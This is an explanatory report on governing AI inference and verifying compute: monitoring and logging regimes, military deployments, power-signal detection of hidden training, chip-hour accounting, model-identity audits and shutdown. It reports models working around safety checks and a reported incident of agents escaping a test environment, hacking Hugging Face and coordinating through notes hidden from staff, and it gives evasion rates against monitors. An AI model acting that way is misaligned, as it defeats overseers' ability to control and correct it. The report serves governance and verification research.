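Microsoft also limits where its reviewers work. For OpenAI models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees who read flagged text are located there. This protects European customers from review by staff elsewhere, but evidence can be split between regions because Microsoft keeps a separate store in each. For example, an attacker with accounts in Frankfurt and Virginia would leave part of the evidence in each region's store.

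#### Zero retention and logs that customers keep

Zero retention leaves the live classifiers in place but removes the text that a later review would need. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off human review and warns that detection may then be less accurate. By default, Google exempts customers with a master agreement from human review of their use of Google's own models, but not customers on its standard online terms. Customers with master agreements are probably larger on average, so the heaviest users may get the least human review.

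In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the log in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's software searches it for signs of serious misuse. Warnings go to the customer's security team, and no one at Anthropic has to read the text. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable. On Bedrock, this zero retention lasts until 31 December 2026.

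This works well against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, since the customer wants to catch both. It works less well if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the customer. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including big American banks, and may consider that risk small for such companies. The announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a warning.

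### Air-gapped sites and downloaded weights

An air-gapped installation can run the same monitoring software as any other site, because classifiers don't need the internet. The customer can also keep a log and appoint reviewers. But the developer receives nothing unless the customer carries records out, and someone has to bring in each new version of the classifiers by hand. OpenAI's o3 deployment at Los Alamos is close to this arrangement.

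Governments that want more control can also buy something between a public cloud and an air-gapped site. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft service whose customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so Microsoft can't read their stored data. In other cases, a local company runs the cloud. Both arrangements limit foreign access to a customer's data, but they can also prevent the cloud company or the model's developer from checking for misuse.

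Monitoring is weaker still when the weights are downloaded, because whoever runs the model can delete the classifiers, switch off the log and retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer has no technical means of finding out. When Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 for its coding product, the rollouts ran on machines Cursor had arranged, and that set-up didn't require the model's original developer to see them.

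A cloud company may still be able to monitor someone who runs downloaded weights in its cloud. When Microsoft hosts other companies' models behind its own endpoint, it can screen prompts and answers for harmful content if the content filter is on. If a customer instead rents bare machines and installs the model, the cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but ordinarily doesn't see the prompts.

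### Two military cases

Military customers are often the hardest to monitor, because they use closed networks and have strong reasons to keep outsiders from reading their traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic have described very different positions.

#### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the US Department of War's classified networks. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agreement followed President Trump's order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. Anthropic had rejected the department's final offer over limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

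OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI presents "cloud-only deployment" as one of the main safeguards. The models run in the cloud with classifiers that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI won't install the models on edge devices (machines in the field, such as drones). Staff with security clearances will also be involved. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the department respects the limits.

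The agreement drew immediate criticism. Fortune reported a boycott by ChatGPT users and new questions about mass surveillance, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the "optics don't look good". Some of the doubts were about the contract, which allows "all lawful purposes" and so seems to leave a lot to the government's interpretation of the law. Anthropic had argued that the contracts it had seen would not uphold its own limits.

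OpenAI answered that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law wouldn't loosen the limits. It also said it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms. On 2 March it added wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

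The cloud-only rule gives OpenAI control over the request path. It is also a reasonable barrier to weapons that must keep working when an enemy jams their connection, but a weaker one to a model in a data centre that chooses targets and sends instructions to a drone by radio. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, but a weapon with a reliable connection might not. For such weapons, the limit depends on the classifiers and the contract, which bans using the model to direct weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

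Surveillance is also hard for a classifier to recognise. A request to summarise 5,000 messages looks much the same whether the messages come from foreign soldiers or from Americans, and the text may not show how the department got them. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask, but only if they knew that the request needed checking.

#### Claude and the strike in Minab

Also on 28 February, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile strike on a school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours with the help of an AI platform that ran Claude. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said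 this kind of use didn't break Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Other parties' accounts don't establish whether Claude helped to select the school. Science Friday relayed New York Times reporting that US officials thought AI was probably not to blame. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the platform, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

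Amodei's answer is consistent with Anthropic's statement, made the same month as the strike, that it did not monitor the use of Claude Gov. Investigators could have used a log of requests and answers to check whether anyone had asked Claude about the school. They would also need the military's own records to learn how much weight an officer gave to the answer.

OpenAI's agreement suggests that a classified network doesn't have to exclude the developer if the customer allows the developer's classifiers and cleared staff inside. Outsiders can't check how well this works in practice because there is no public record of it.

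### Monitoring at the training site

A developer that owns its training site controls every step between a request to a model and the response, and has no outside customers to negotiate with, so it can read everything the model writes and keep the records for as long as it likes. It can also see reasoning that customers may not get. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Google's programming interface returns a cryptographic signature instead of the full text. Even the full reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it sometimes doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

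Reinforcement learning produces its own records, because the trainer has to receive each rollout to learn from it, even when another company's machines generate the rollouts. Software has to read nearly all of these records because there is so much text. For example, a single training step with 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts per task and 16,000 tokens per attempt produces 256 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 novels' worth of text.

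Monitoring a model's text isn't enough if the model can run code, because it may reach external systems, as earlier Claude models did. A developer also has to watch or restrict the network traffic, as Cursor does in its training environments.

#### Do customer safeguards apply there?

Developers can't copy all their customer safeguards to the training site, because some would interfere with training and testing. To train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, a developer has to show it such requests, which an input classifier would block. Testers also need versions of a model without the usual protections to find out what it can do, and outside evaluators have tested such versions for Anthropic.

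Internal use also requires a different kind of monitoring. Classifiers on customer traffic mostly detect requests for help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. When a model works on the developer's own code, the developer also has to watch for harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports such actions, which include working around safety checks, in under 0.01% of monitored outputs.

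That is a low rate, but it can still mean many incidents. If the hypothetical developer's 20,000 internal agents each produced 500 outputs a day, 0.01% would be 1,000 a day. The figure also includes only what the monitoring caught. If the software missed half of such behaviour, the true rate would be twice as high, and reviewers couldn't tell from the log alone.

When a developer monitors its own staff and models, nobody outside the company would notice if it stopped. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report was a partial outside check, although Anthropic supplied the evidence. European law may eventually require more. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis finding that the EU's AI Act applies to internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what this should mean for running a model.

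### What a survey of twenty mechanisms found

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference: six for monitoring, seven for verifying the monitoring, and seven for enforcement. They range from counting the tokens in each request to suspending a customer. Ansari based the ratings on academic papers and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, and chose the more cautious rating when the evidence conflicted.

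The ratings describe how close each mechanism is to use:

| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Account checks, output filters, rate limits |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Attestation of the hardware and software that ran a request |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Monitoring the energy that each request uses |

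"Deployable" here means that a big provider already sells the underlying technology, even if a regulator couldn't rely on it. For example, companies can already report the results of tests on their models, but an outsider has to trust that the report is honest.

Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against different adversaries, including users and deployers (the organisations that serve a model) at three levels of capability. The number he rated adequate falls quickly as the adversary gets stronger.

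| Adversary's capability | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Deployers are harder to control because most of the mechanisms run on the deployer's own systems. A state that runs a model on its own machines can switch off the filters and falsify the log. Only attestation, rate limits and cryptographic signatures on a model's tool use were even partly useful against such a state.

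The pattern is more convincing than the individual ratings. A second rater checked only seven of the 20 readiness ratings, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.74 with credit for near misses and 0.53 without. Some of the adversary ratings are also hard to explain. For example, Ansari rates attestation adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against a weak one. The details also go out of date quickly. The paper lists Google's log retention for the most advanced outside models as 60 days, but by August Google Cloud listed 30.

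Coverage falls further when a model runs locally. Ansari didn't rate local use separately, since his evidence comes from commercial services, but he treats it as a limit on all the others. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private computer has no provider to check an account, filter an answer or keep a log. In his view, only control over the chips themselves remains. The hypothetical developer's air-gapped installation is in a similar position because a government agency runs it. If the agency turned off the classifiers, none of the 20 mechanisms would be adequate to stop it.

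## Auditing what a site runs

An auditor usually wants to know one of two things about a data centre: whether it is training a model or only serving finished ones, and whether the model it serves is the one that someone tested. The hypothetical developer says it trains only on its campus and uses its 30 inference sites only to serve customers. Its logs would probably support that, but a government that doesn't trust the logs needs evidence the developer can't easily fake.

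### Why it matters whether a site is training

Some proposed international agreements would restrict large training runs but allow inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would monitor training runs above $10^{22}$ calculations and prohibit post-training of existing models above $10^{23}$. It would let people keep using models whose weights are already public, on the grounds that there is no feasible way to stop them.

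Two ordinary servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, can do $10^{22}$ calculations in about a week, which is enough to reach the monitoring threshold. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ is a thousand times higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that proposed agreements generally use lower thresholds than existing laws do, and that people disagree about whether post-training and inference should count towards the thresholds. Any agreement that treats training and inference differently needs inspectors who can tell them apart.

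### How training shows up in the power supply

In ordinary training, all the chips draw less power while they exchange corrections between steps, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the rhythm at about one cycle per second, with power dropping roughly 30% during each exchange.

The power draw of inference servers doesn't rise and fall together. Requests arrive irregularly, and the serving software keeps adding requests to each batch and removing them, so one server's peaks often coincide with another's dips. If $N$ chips each vary by $a$ watts, their combined variation is about $Na$ watts when they vary together but only about $\sqrt{N}\,a$ watts when they vary independently. For 10,000 chips that each vary by 100 watts, the combined variation is about 1 megawatt in training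 and 10 kilowatts in inference.

Even on a single chip, training differs from inference. During training, the chip calculates an answer and then works out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many calculations as the answer did. It then updates the weights. This step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

### Four tests of the signal

The easiest place to look for these differences is the chip's own sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their software separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06%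 of the other work as training.

The counters contain no information about a model's weights or data, which makes them easier for companies to accept. But the operator controls the software that reads them and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that protects the counters from tampering, signs the readings and checks the monitoring software.

An inspector can measure electricity use from outside, without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though the models in the test were not in its training data. The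 weight update was the most recognisable part of training. Someone has to attach the probes, though, and probably keep watch over them.

A single meter on the building's power supply would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this in a simulation in which one large job used 90% of the AI machines' peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. Their detector searched each five-minute window for a regular rhythm in power use and tracked the rhythm if it drifted. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the windows without one. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately. Two readings a second were enough, so a basic meter would do.

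These three methods look for training, whereas Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, looked for anything the operator had not declared. He recorded the current of one H200 for 23.4 hours and fitted a monitor only to the declared work, inference and idling. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

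The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was serving for only about 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes. However, such a short test can't rule out a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour while the chip is serving, which would be far too many for a site with thousands of chips.

An alarm from this monitor also shows only that work is undeclared, not that it is training. The alarm stayed on almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work. The monitor relies on a recording of permitted work, and if that recording is corrupt, it can miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly test the monitor with known training.

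All four studies also tested operators who try to hide training.

| Study | Undisguised training | Under attempted evasion | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy over all workloads | 43–87% in the hardest cases; at least 99.6% on machines using several chips | 1–8 chips |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% in three cases; 48–88% in the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule | 1 chip |
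| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of five-minute windows | As little as 27% of five-minute windows; at least 87% of runs over a day | Simulation |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | 1 chip |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because accuracy depends on the mix of workloads and a five-second window is a different test from a whole day. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, hiding a training run reduced training speed by 28–69%. In a small experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, the schedules that were best at evading the building's meter needed 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. If hiding a run takes twice as many chips, the operator may find it harder to conceal the chips themselves.

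### Three false alarms a day

A day has 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a site that never trains would produce about three alarms a day, and the hypothetical developer's 30 inference sites would together produce about 86. No inspectorate could investigate them all, and if it started ignoring alarms, it would miss real training too.

The remedy is to combine evidence over time. Suppose inspectors act only when at least ten of a day's 288 windows raise an alarm. If the false alarms are independent, an innocent site would have ten or more on about one day in 1,350, so 30 sites together would cause one false investigation roughly every six weeks. A run that the detector flagged in 8% of windows would produce about 23 alarms a day, and inspectors would almost certainly catch it. A run flagged in 2% of windows would produce about six, and they would miss it on most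 days.

Kimpson and colleagues used a more sensitive method that updates the evidence after each window and can raise an alarm at any time. It gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. It caught 44% of the hardest-to-detect disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. The other 13% were so close to the background that waiting longer might not have helped.

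Combining windows doesn't help if the false alarms have a lasting cause. A large batch of inference can repeat the same calculation in a regular rhythm, and the circuit that controls a chip's power can also produce a regular rhythm. A site with either could raise false alarms all day, and combining them would only strengthen the evidence against it. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator for an explanation and check it, as nuclear inspectors do with an anomaly.

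### Full-size sites and rollouts

None of the four studies measured a working AI data centre. Those that used real hardware recorded at most eight chips in one job, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. The simulation's model of training was based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference power and haven't checked it against real traces.

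The rhythm could also be too slow to detect. The simulated detector searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. By one estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds for each training step. If its power rose and fell once per step, the rhythm would be about 0.16 cycles a second, below that range. Inspectors could search for slower rhythms but would need longer stretches of data.

Better measurements still wouldn't settle the case of reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts is inference. The partner's 11 sites could spend every night generating rollouts for the developer's next model, and a perfect detector would show that none was updating weights. Kimpson's check could also miss this contribution to training, because the operator could truthfully declare the work as inference.

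Generating rollouts for training involves the same calculation as serving customers. However, the rollouts go back to a trainer instead of to customers, and the machines receive new weights after each training step. Inspectors could look for these differences in network traffic or the operator's records, but power readings would not reveal them.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking the work that an operator declares and checking that there is no undeclared work. Inspectors can do both at a known site by accounting for chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an arrangement in which the operator keeps a register of every job and inspectors verify as many entries as they can, then assess whether the unverified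 time would be enough for a prohibited run.

If a site has $N$ chips for $T$ hours and the inspectors have verified $V$ chip-hours, the unverified time is

$$U = NT - V.$$

The site passes if $U$ is less than $F/q$, where $F$ is the limit on calculations and $q$ is the number each chip can do per hour. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At the speed given above, 16 chips take a week, or 2,688 chip-hours, to do $10^{22}$ calculations.

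| Limit on calculations | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the month inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 2.7 million | 63% |
| $10^{23}$ | 26,880 | 99.6% |
| $10^{22}$ | 2,688 | 99.96% |

The inspectors could leave more than a third of the site's work unexplained under the EU's threshold, but they would have to explain nearly all of it under the proposed agreement's lower limits. An operator could also spread a training run over several months or sites, so the inspectors would need to add up the unverified time across months and sites.

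#### What the electricity bill can add

A power meter might seem to offer a simple check on the total. If a site uses energy $E$ and its overheads, such as cooling, use $E_0$, the number of calculations is

$$C = \frac{E-E_0}{e},$$

where $e$ is the energy per calculation. The trouble is that $e$ varies a lot, for example with the length of the numbers the chip is working with, and the operator controls most of what affects it.

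Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the range on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at its declared settings. That figure is a theoretical ceiling, but one schedule they tested hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted further restrictions, the ceiling fell to 0.059.

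At the 10,000-chip site, 5.9% of a month is about 425,000 chip-hours, enough for $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ calculations. If the A100 results held at such a site, this regime could rule out a run of $10^{25}$ calculations in a month, but even a regime this strict could not rule out one of $10^{23}$.

A chip that securely counted its own calculations would be more precise. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that such counters still need research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they don't cover machines a company owns itself unless it keeps similar records.

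#### Re-running a sample

To check that a job in the register happened, inspectors can repeat part of it. For a training run, the operator hands over a snapshot of the weights, the data used next, the code and the following snapshot. The inspectors repeat the training steps between the two snapshots and check whether their result matches the second one. For inference, they repeat some requests and compare the answers with the originals. Small differences don't prove cheating, because chips can round differently when they add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors therefore need to allow a tolerance or use software that fixes the order.

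If a fraction $f$ of the declared work is false, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen pieces include at least one false one is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

Suppose the 10,000-chip site divides its month into 7,200 pieces of 1,000 chip-hours each. A secret run of $10^{25}$ calculations would take up 37% of the pieces, so inspectors who re-ran seven at random would have a 96% chance of finding it. A run of $10^{23}$ would take up only 0.37%, and inspectors would have to re-run about 800 pieces, or 11% of the site's work, for a 95% chance.

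The inspectors also need somewhere to run the checks. Neither side would want the other to control the machines, because the code and weights are among the most valuable things a developer has. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, suggests building a data centre that both sides have verified, which could run the checks and reveal only whether the declaration was true. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

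*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. Five include limits on bandwidth or latency.

### Letting chips serve but not train together

Limits on bandwidth make large training runs impractically slow but leave text inference almost unaffected, so inspectors don't have to work out what the chips are doing. The links within a group of, say, 128 chips stay fast, so the group can run a large model, but the links between groups are very slow.

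This works because text is tiny compared with the corrections that chips exchange in training. In Scher and Thiergart's example, based on Llama 3.1 405B, each group would have to send and receive 405 billion corrections every 6.2 seconds. At two bytes each, those take up about 810 gigabytes (GB).

| Traffic in or out of a group of 128 chips | Data rate |
|---|---|
| Corrections in ordinary training | 131 GB a second |
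| Corrections after a 10,000-fold reduction | 13.1 megabytes a second |
| Text requests | 85 kilobytes a second |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes a second |

The second row accounts for training methods that exchange corrections less often and compress them. At the limit of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) a second, training with these methods would still be about 100 times too slow. The row's allowance for them looks reasonable so far. Covenant-72B, the large decentralised run, reduced its traffic about 4,400-fold, but each participant's upload would still take 4.4 hours per round at this limit. Further advances in distributed training could make the limit too loose. Scher and Thiergart present it as an illustration, not a recommendation.

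The limit would also hinder rollouts, which a power meter can't detect. A 40 GB update to a trillion-weight model would take 3.7 days to reach a group, while a step of reinforcement learning can take 15 or 20 minutes. Loading a whole model at that speed would take months, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could use it to refresh the weights for rollouts, but the weights would be 140 to 190 steps out of date by the next fast connection.

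Inspectors could enforce the limit with ordinary network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing any code. However, the limit would slow transfers for customers who send more than text. A 5-megabyte photograph would take 40 seconds to arrive, even if nobody else was using the connection. The limit therefore suits a site that serves only text, but it would defeat the purpose of one that Microsoft or DeepSeek built to switch between training and serving.

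### Is it the model that someone tested?

An auditor may know that a site only serves customers without knowing which model it serves. The operator might load an older version by mistake, compress the model to save money or leave out a safety update. It might also switch to a cheaper model and keep charging for the expensive one. In all these cases, test results for the original model may not apply to what the site is running.

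An audit of what a site runs starts with a version record, which lists each version of the model, the tests done on it, and which sites ran it and when. The record also has to cover the instructions and classifiers used with the model, since two products with the same weights can behave differently. Without such a record, an inspector who identifies the model on a machine has nothing to compare it with.

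The record can identify the weights by a fingerprint, a short code that a standard formula computes from the whole file. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces a 32-byte code for a file of any size, and changing a single weight gives a completely different code. A machine that reads 2 GB a second could fingerprint a 2-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. The auditor needs only the code, so the weights never have to leave the site.

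A file's fingerprint changes if any part of the file changes, which causes practical problems. Companies often round the weights to shorter numbers for serving, or rearrange them for different chips, and each converted file has its own fingerprint. The record has to include every fingerprint, and someone has to check that the rounding didn't change the model's behaviour. A file's fingerprint also doesn't prove that the site is using that file, because the tested model could be on the disk while the chips run another.

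#### Attestation

Attestation can connect the fingerprint to the running model if the hardware's signed statement covers the weights as well as the software. The auditor checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one in the version record. The signed statement should include a random number the auditor has just chosen, so the operator can't reuse an old statement.

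Scher and Thiergart suggest running a model inside protected hardware during both testing and deployment, so that an outsider can confirm that the deployed code and weights are the ones that were tested. But they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues add that a government may not trust a chip's supplier, and that operators might have to replace chips that lack secure features.

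A statement about one machine doesn't cover the others. If an inference site has 1,000 servers and 990 produce valid statements, the other ten could be running anything. For full coverage, each answer would need a signature from the protected machine that produced it.

#### Testing from outside

An auditor without access to the site can still send requests and study the answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outsiders typically see only a fixed user interface, although many auditing methods assume they can control the settings or read internal logs. Methods that work from text alone are statistical.

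*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares answers from a public service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor ranks all the answers by a score. If both sets come from the same model, the service's answers should be spread evenly among the trusted ones. The test is meant to detect compression and retraining of the model as well as complete replacement. Its prompts look like ordinary traffic so that a dishonest provider can't single them out.

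Honest providers complicate such comparisons. They use different settings for how adventurous the model's word choice is, for example, or add their own hidden instructions, and these change the text even when the model is the right one. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to allow for this. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own machines and measures how surprising each word of an answer is to the model. An answer of $L$ tokens gets the score

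$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance the model itself would predict. Answers from the claimed model should mostly score near zero. The auditor first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, which probably comes from the provider's settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

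The researchers tried this on 26 services they judged honest, each offering one of two open-weight models with 27 or 31 billion weights. The test wrongly flagged each service in at most 6.9% of audits. They then simulated providers that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test detected this in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, it never detected the switch, even with 400 requests. The rank-based test detected nothing in the settings where the researchers compared the two tests, though they had adapted it themselves and used answers of at most 30 tokens.

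The three settings with the worst results all involved swapping a model for its own previous release. That is discouraging for safety audits, where an auditor may need to tell whether a provider is using last month's version or this month's. A safety update might change only a few kinds of answer, and an auditor whose prompts didn't elicit those answers could see no difference.

Complete replacement is easier to catch. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that sends 250 requests and compares the answers with stored ones from the real model. Across all 240 possible replacements among 16 models, the results for replaced and genuine models were clearly separate, even for models from the same family. The auditor needs a reliable set of earlier answers but not the weights, so the method can also cover models that companies keep private.

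API-TAIL's method needs the weights. Outsiders can use it on open models, and the hypothetical developer could use it to audit its partner, because the developer holds the weights and can pose as an ordinary customer at the 11 partner sites. Each audit in the paper cost less than 16 cents in service charges and took a few minutes on one chip, but auditing a frontier model would cost more. The developer couldn't use the method at the air-gapped installation, which takes no requests from outside.

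### What an inspector can learn on site

Anyone who can enter a site and attach instruments can observe some facts about it, but other facts can be learned only from records or from people who know them.

| Question | At a training site | At an inference site | What needs staff or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much hardware is there? | Number and type of chips | Number and type of chips | The company's total, including chips it rents |
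| Is it training? | Probably, if the power has a steady rhythm | Probably not, if there is no rhythm, but it may be generating rollouts | What each job is for, and where its output goes |
| How much computing has a run used? | A loose upper limit from power | Almost nothing about its share of a run elsewhere | The register of jobs, with data and code for re-running |
| Which model is it? | Fingerprints of the current snapshots | Fingerprints or attestation of the served versions | Which version people tested, and the results |
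| Are the safeguards on? | Whether monitoring of internal use works during the visit | How the service answers test requests | Who can turn the safeguards off, and whether anyone has |
| Where are the other copies? | Only the copies in the building | Only the copies in the building | Records of transfers between sites |

An inference site is usually easier to check than a training site because its permitted work is narrower. A recording of a few models answering requests gives an inspector a useful reference for Kimpson's kind of monitoring. A training site runs experiments, tests and internal agents alongside its main job, and researchers constantly change the code, so a recording of permitted work would soon be out of date. The inference site loses this advantage if its operator also uses it for training at night.

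An inspection also covers only the sites inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They consider satellite searches reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Inspectors would have to look for smaller sites mostly through sales records, building permits and people who have worked there.

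People are also one of the few sources of evidence that need no new technology. Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. The other three are security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. These technical layers still need a lot of research, so the human ones could start sooner. How well the human layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company.

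The people who know most about what a site runs may not work there. A technician who replaces broken chips at one of the partner's 11 sites may not know whether the chips are serving customer requests or generating rollouts. The engineers who schedule the jobs know, but they may work in another country. Inspectors could learn more from a day at the engineers' office than from a month at the site, if the law lets them question the engineers and read the job register.

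## Stopping a training run and withdrawing a model from service

An inspector who finds a prohibited training run needs someone to stop it, and a developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model it has released needs to shut the model down. "Shutting down" a model can mean halting its training, ending the developer's own use of it, withdrawing it from customers, or destroying or disabling every copy. The table gives rough guesses of how long each would take a well-prepared developer.

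| Act | Who has to act | Through what | Time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting training | Whoever controls the trainer | The software that schedules jobs | Minutes | Snapshots; copies on rollout machines |
| Ending internal use | The developer's managers and security staff | Staff permissions and agents' credentials | Minutes to hours; days to clean up | The weights; files and accounts that agents created |
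| Withdrawing a model from customers | Every organisation that serves it | Each organisation's control plane | Hours | The weights at every site |
| Destroying or disabling every copy | Everyone who holds one | Deleting files or destroying keys | Days, or never | Copies nobody knew about; the means to train the model again |

Halting a training run is the easiest step. An engineer cancels the job, and the trainer stops updating the weights. Developers save snapshots regularly because chips often fail, so a halt loses little work. If the hypothetical developer saves one every 30 minutes, even a power cut loses at most half an hour of a run that lasts months. But anyone with access to the latest snapshot can restart the run from it, and the machines that were generating rollouts may still hold a nearly current copy of the weights.

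Ending internal use leaves more to clean up, because agents create things that remain after they stop. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months by leaving notes on a messaging board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. Stopping the agents wouldn't have deleted the notes, and later agents could have used them to continue the work. If each of the hypothetical developer's 20,000 internal agents held three passwords or access keys, the developer would have to cancel 60,000. It may also need other companies' help to close any accounts the agents opened with them.

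### Reaching all 31 sites

If the hypothetical developer wants to withdraw its model everywhere by evening, distance adds almost no delay. A control-plane command to reject all requests for the model would take about a tenth of a second to reach any of the developer's own 18 inference sites, even through 20,000 km of fibre, which is halfway round the world.

At the other 12 sites, the developer has to ask the operator to withdraw the model. The partner will want to confirm that the request is genuine, check its contract and warn its own customers, which could take hours even if its office is near the developer's. The agency that runs the air-gapped installation may take longer or refuse.

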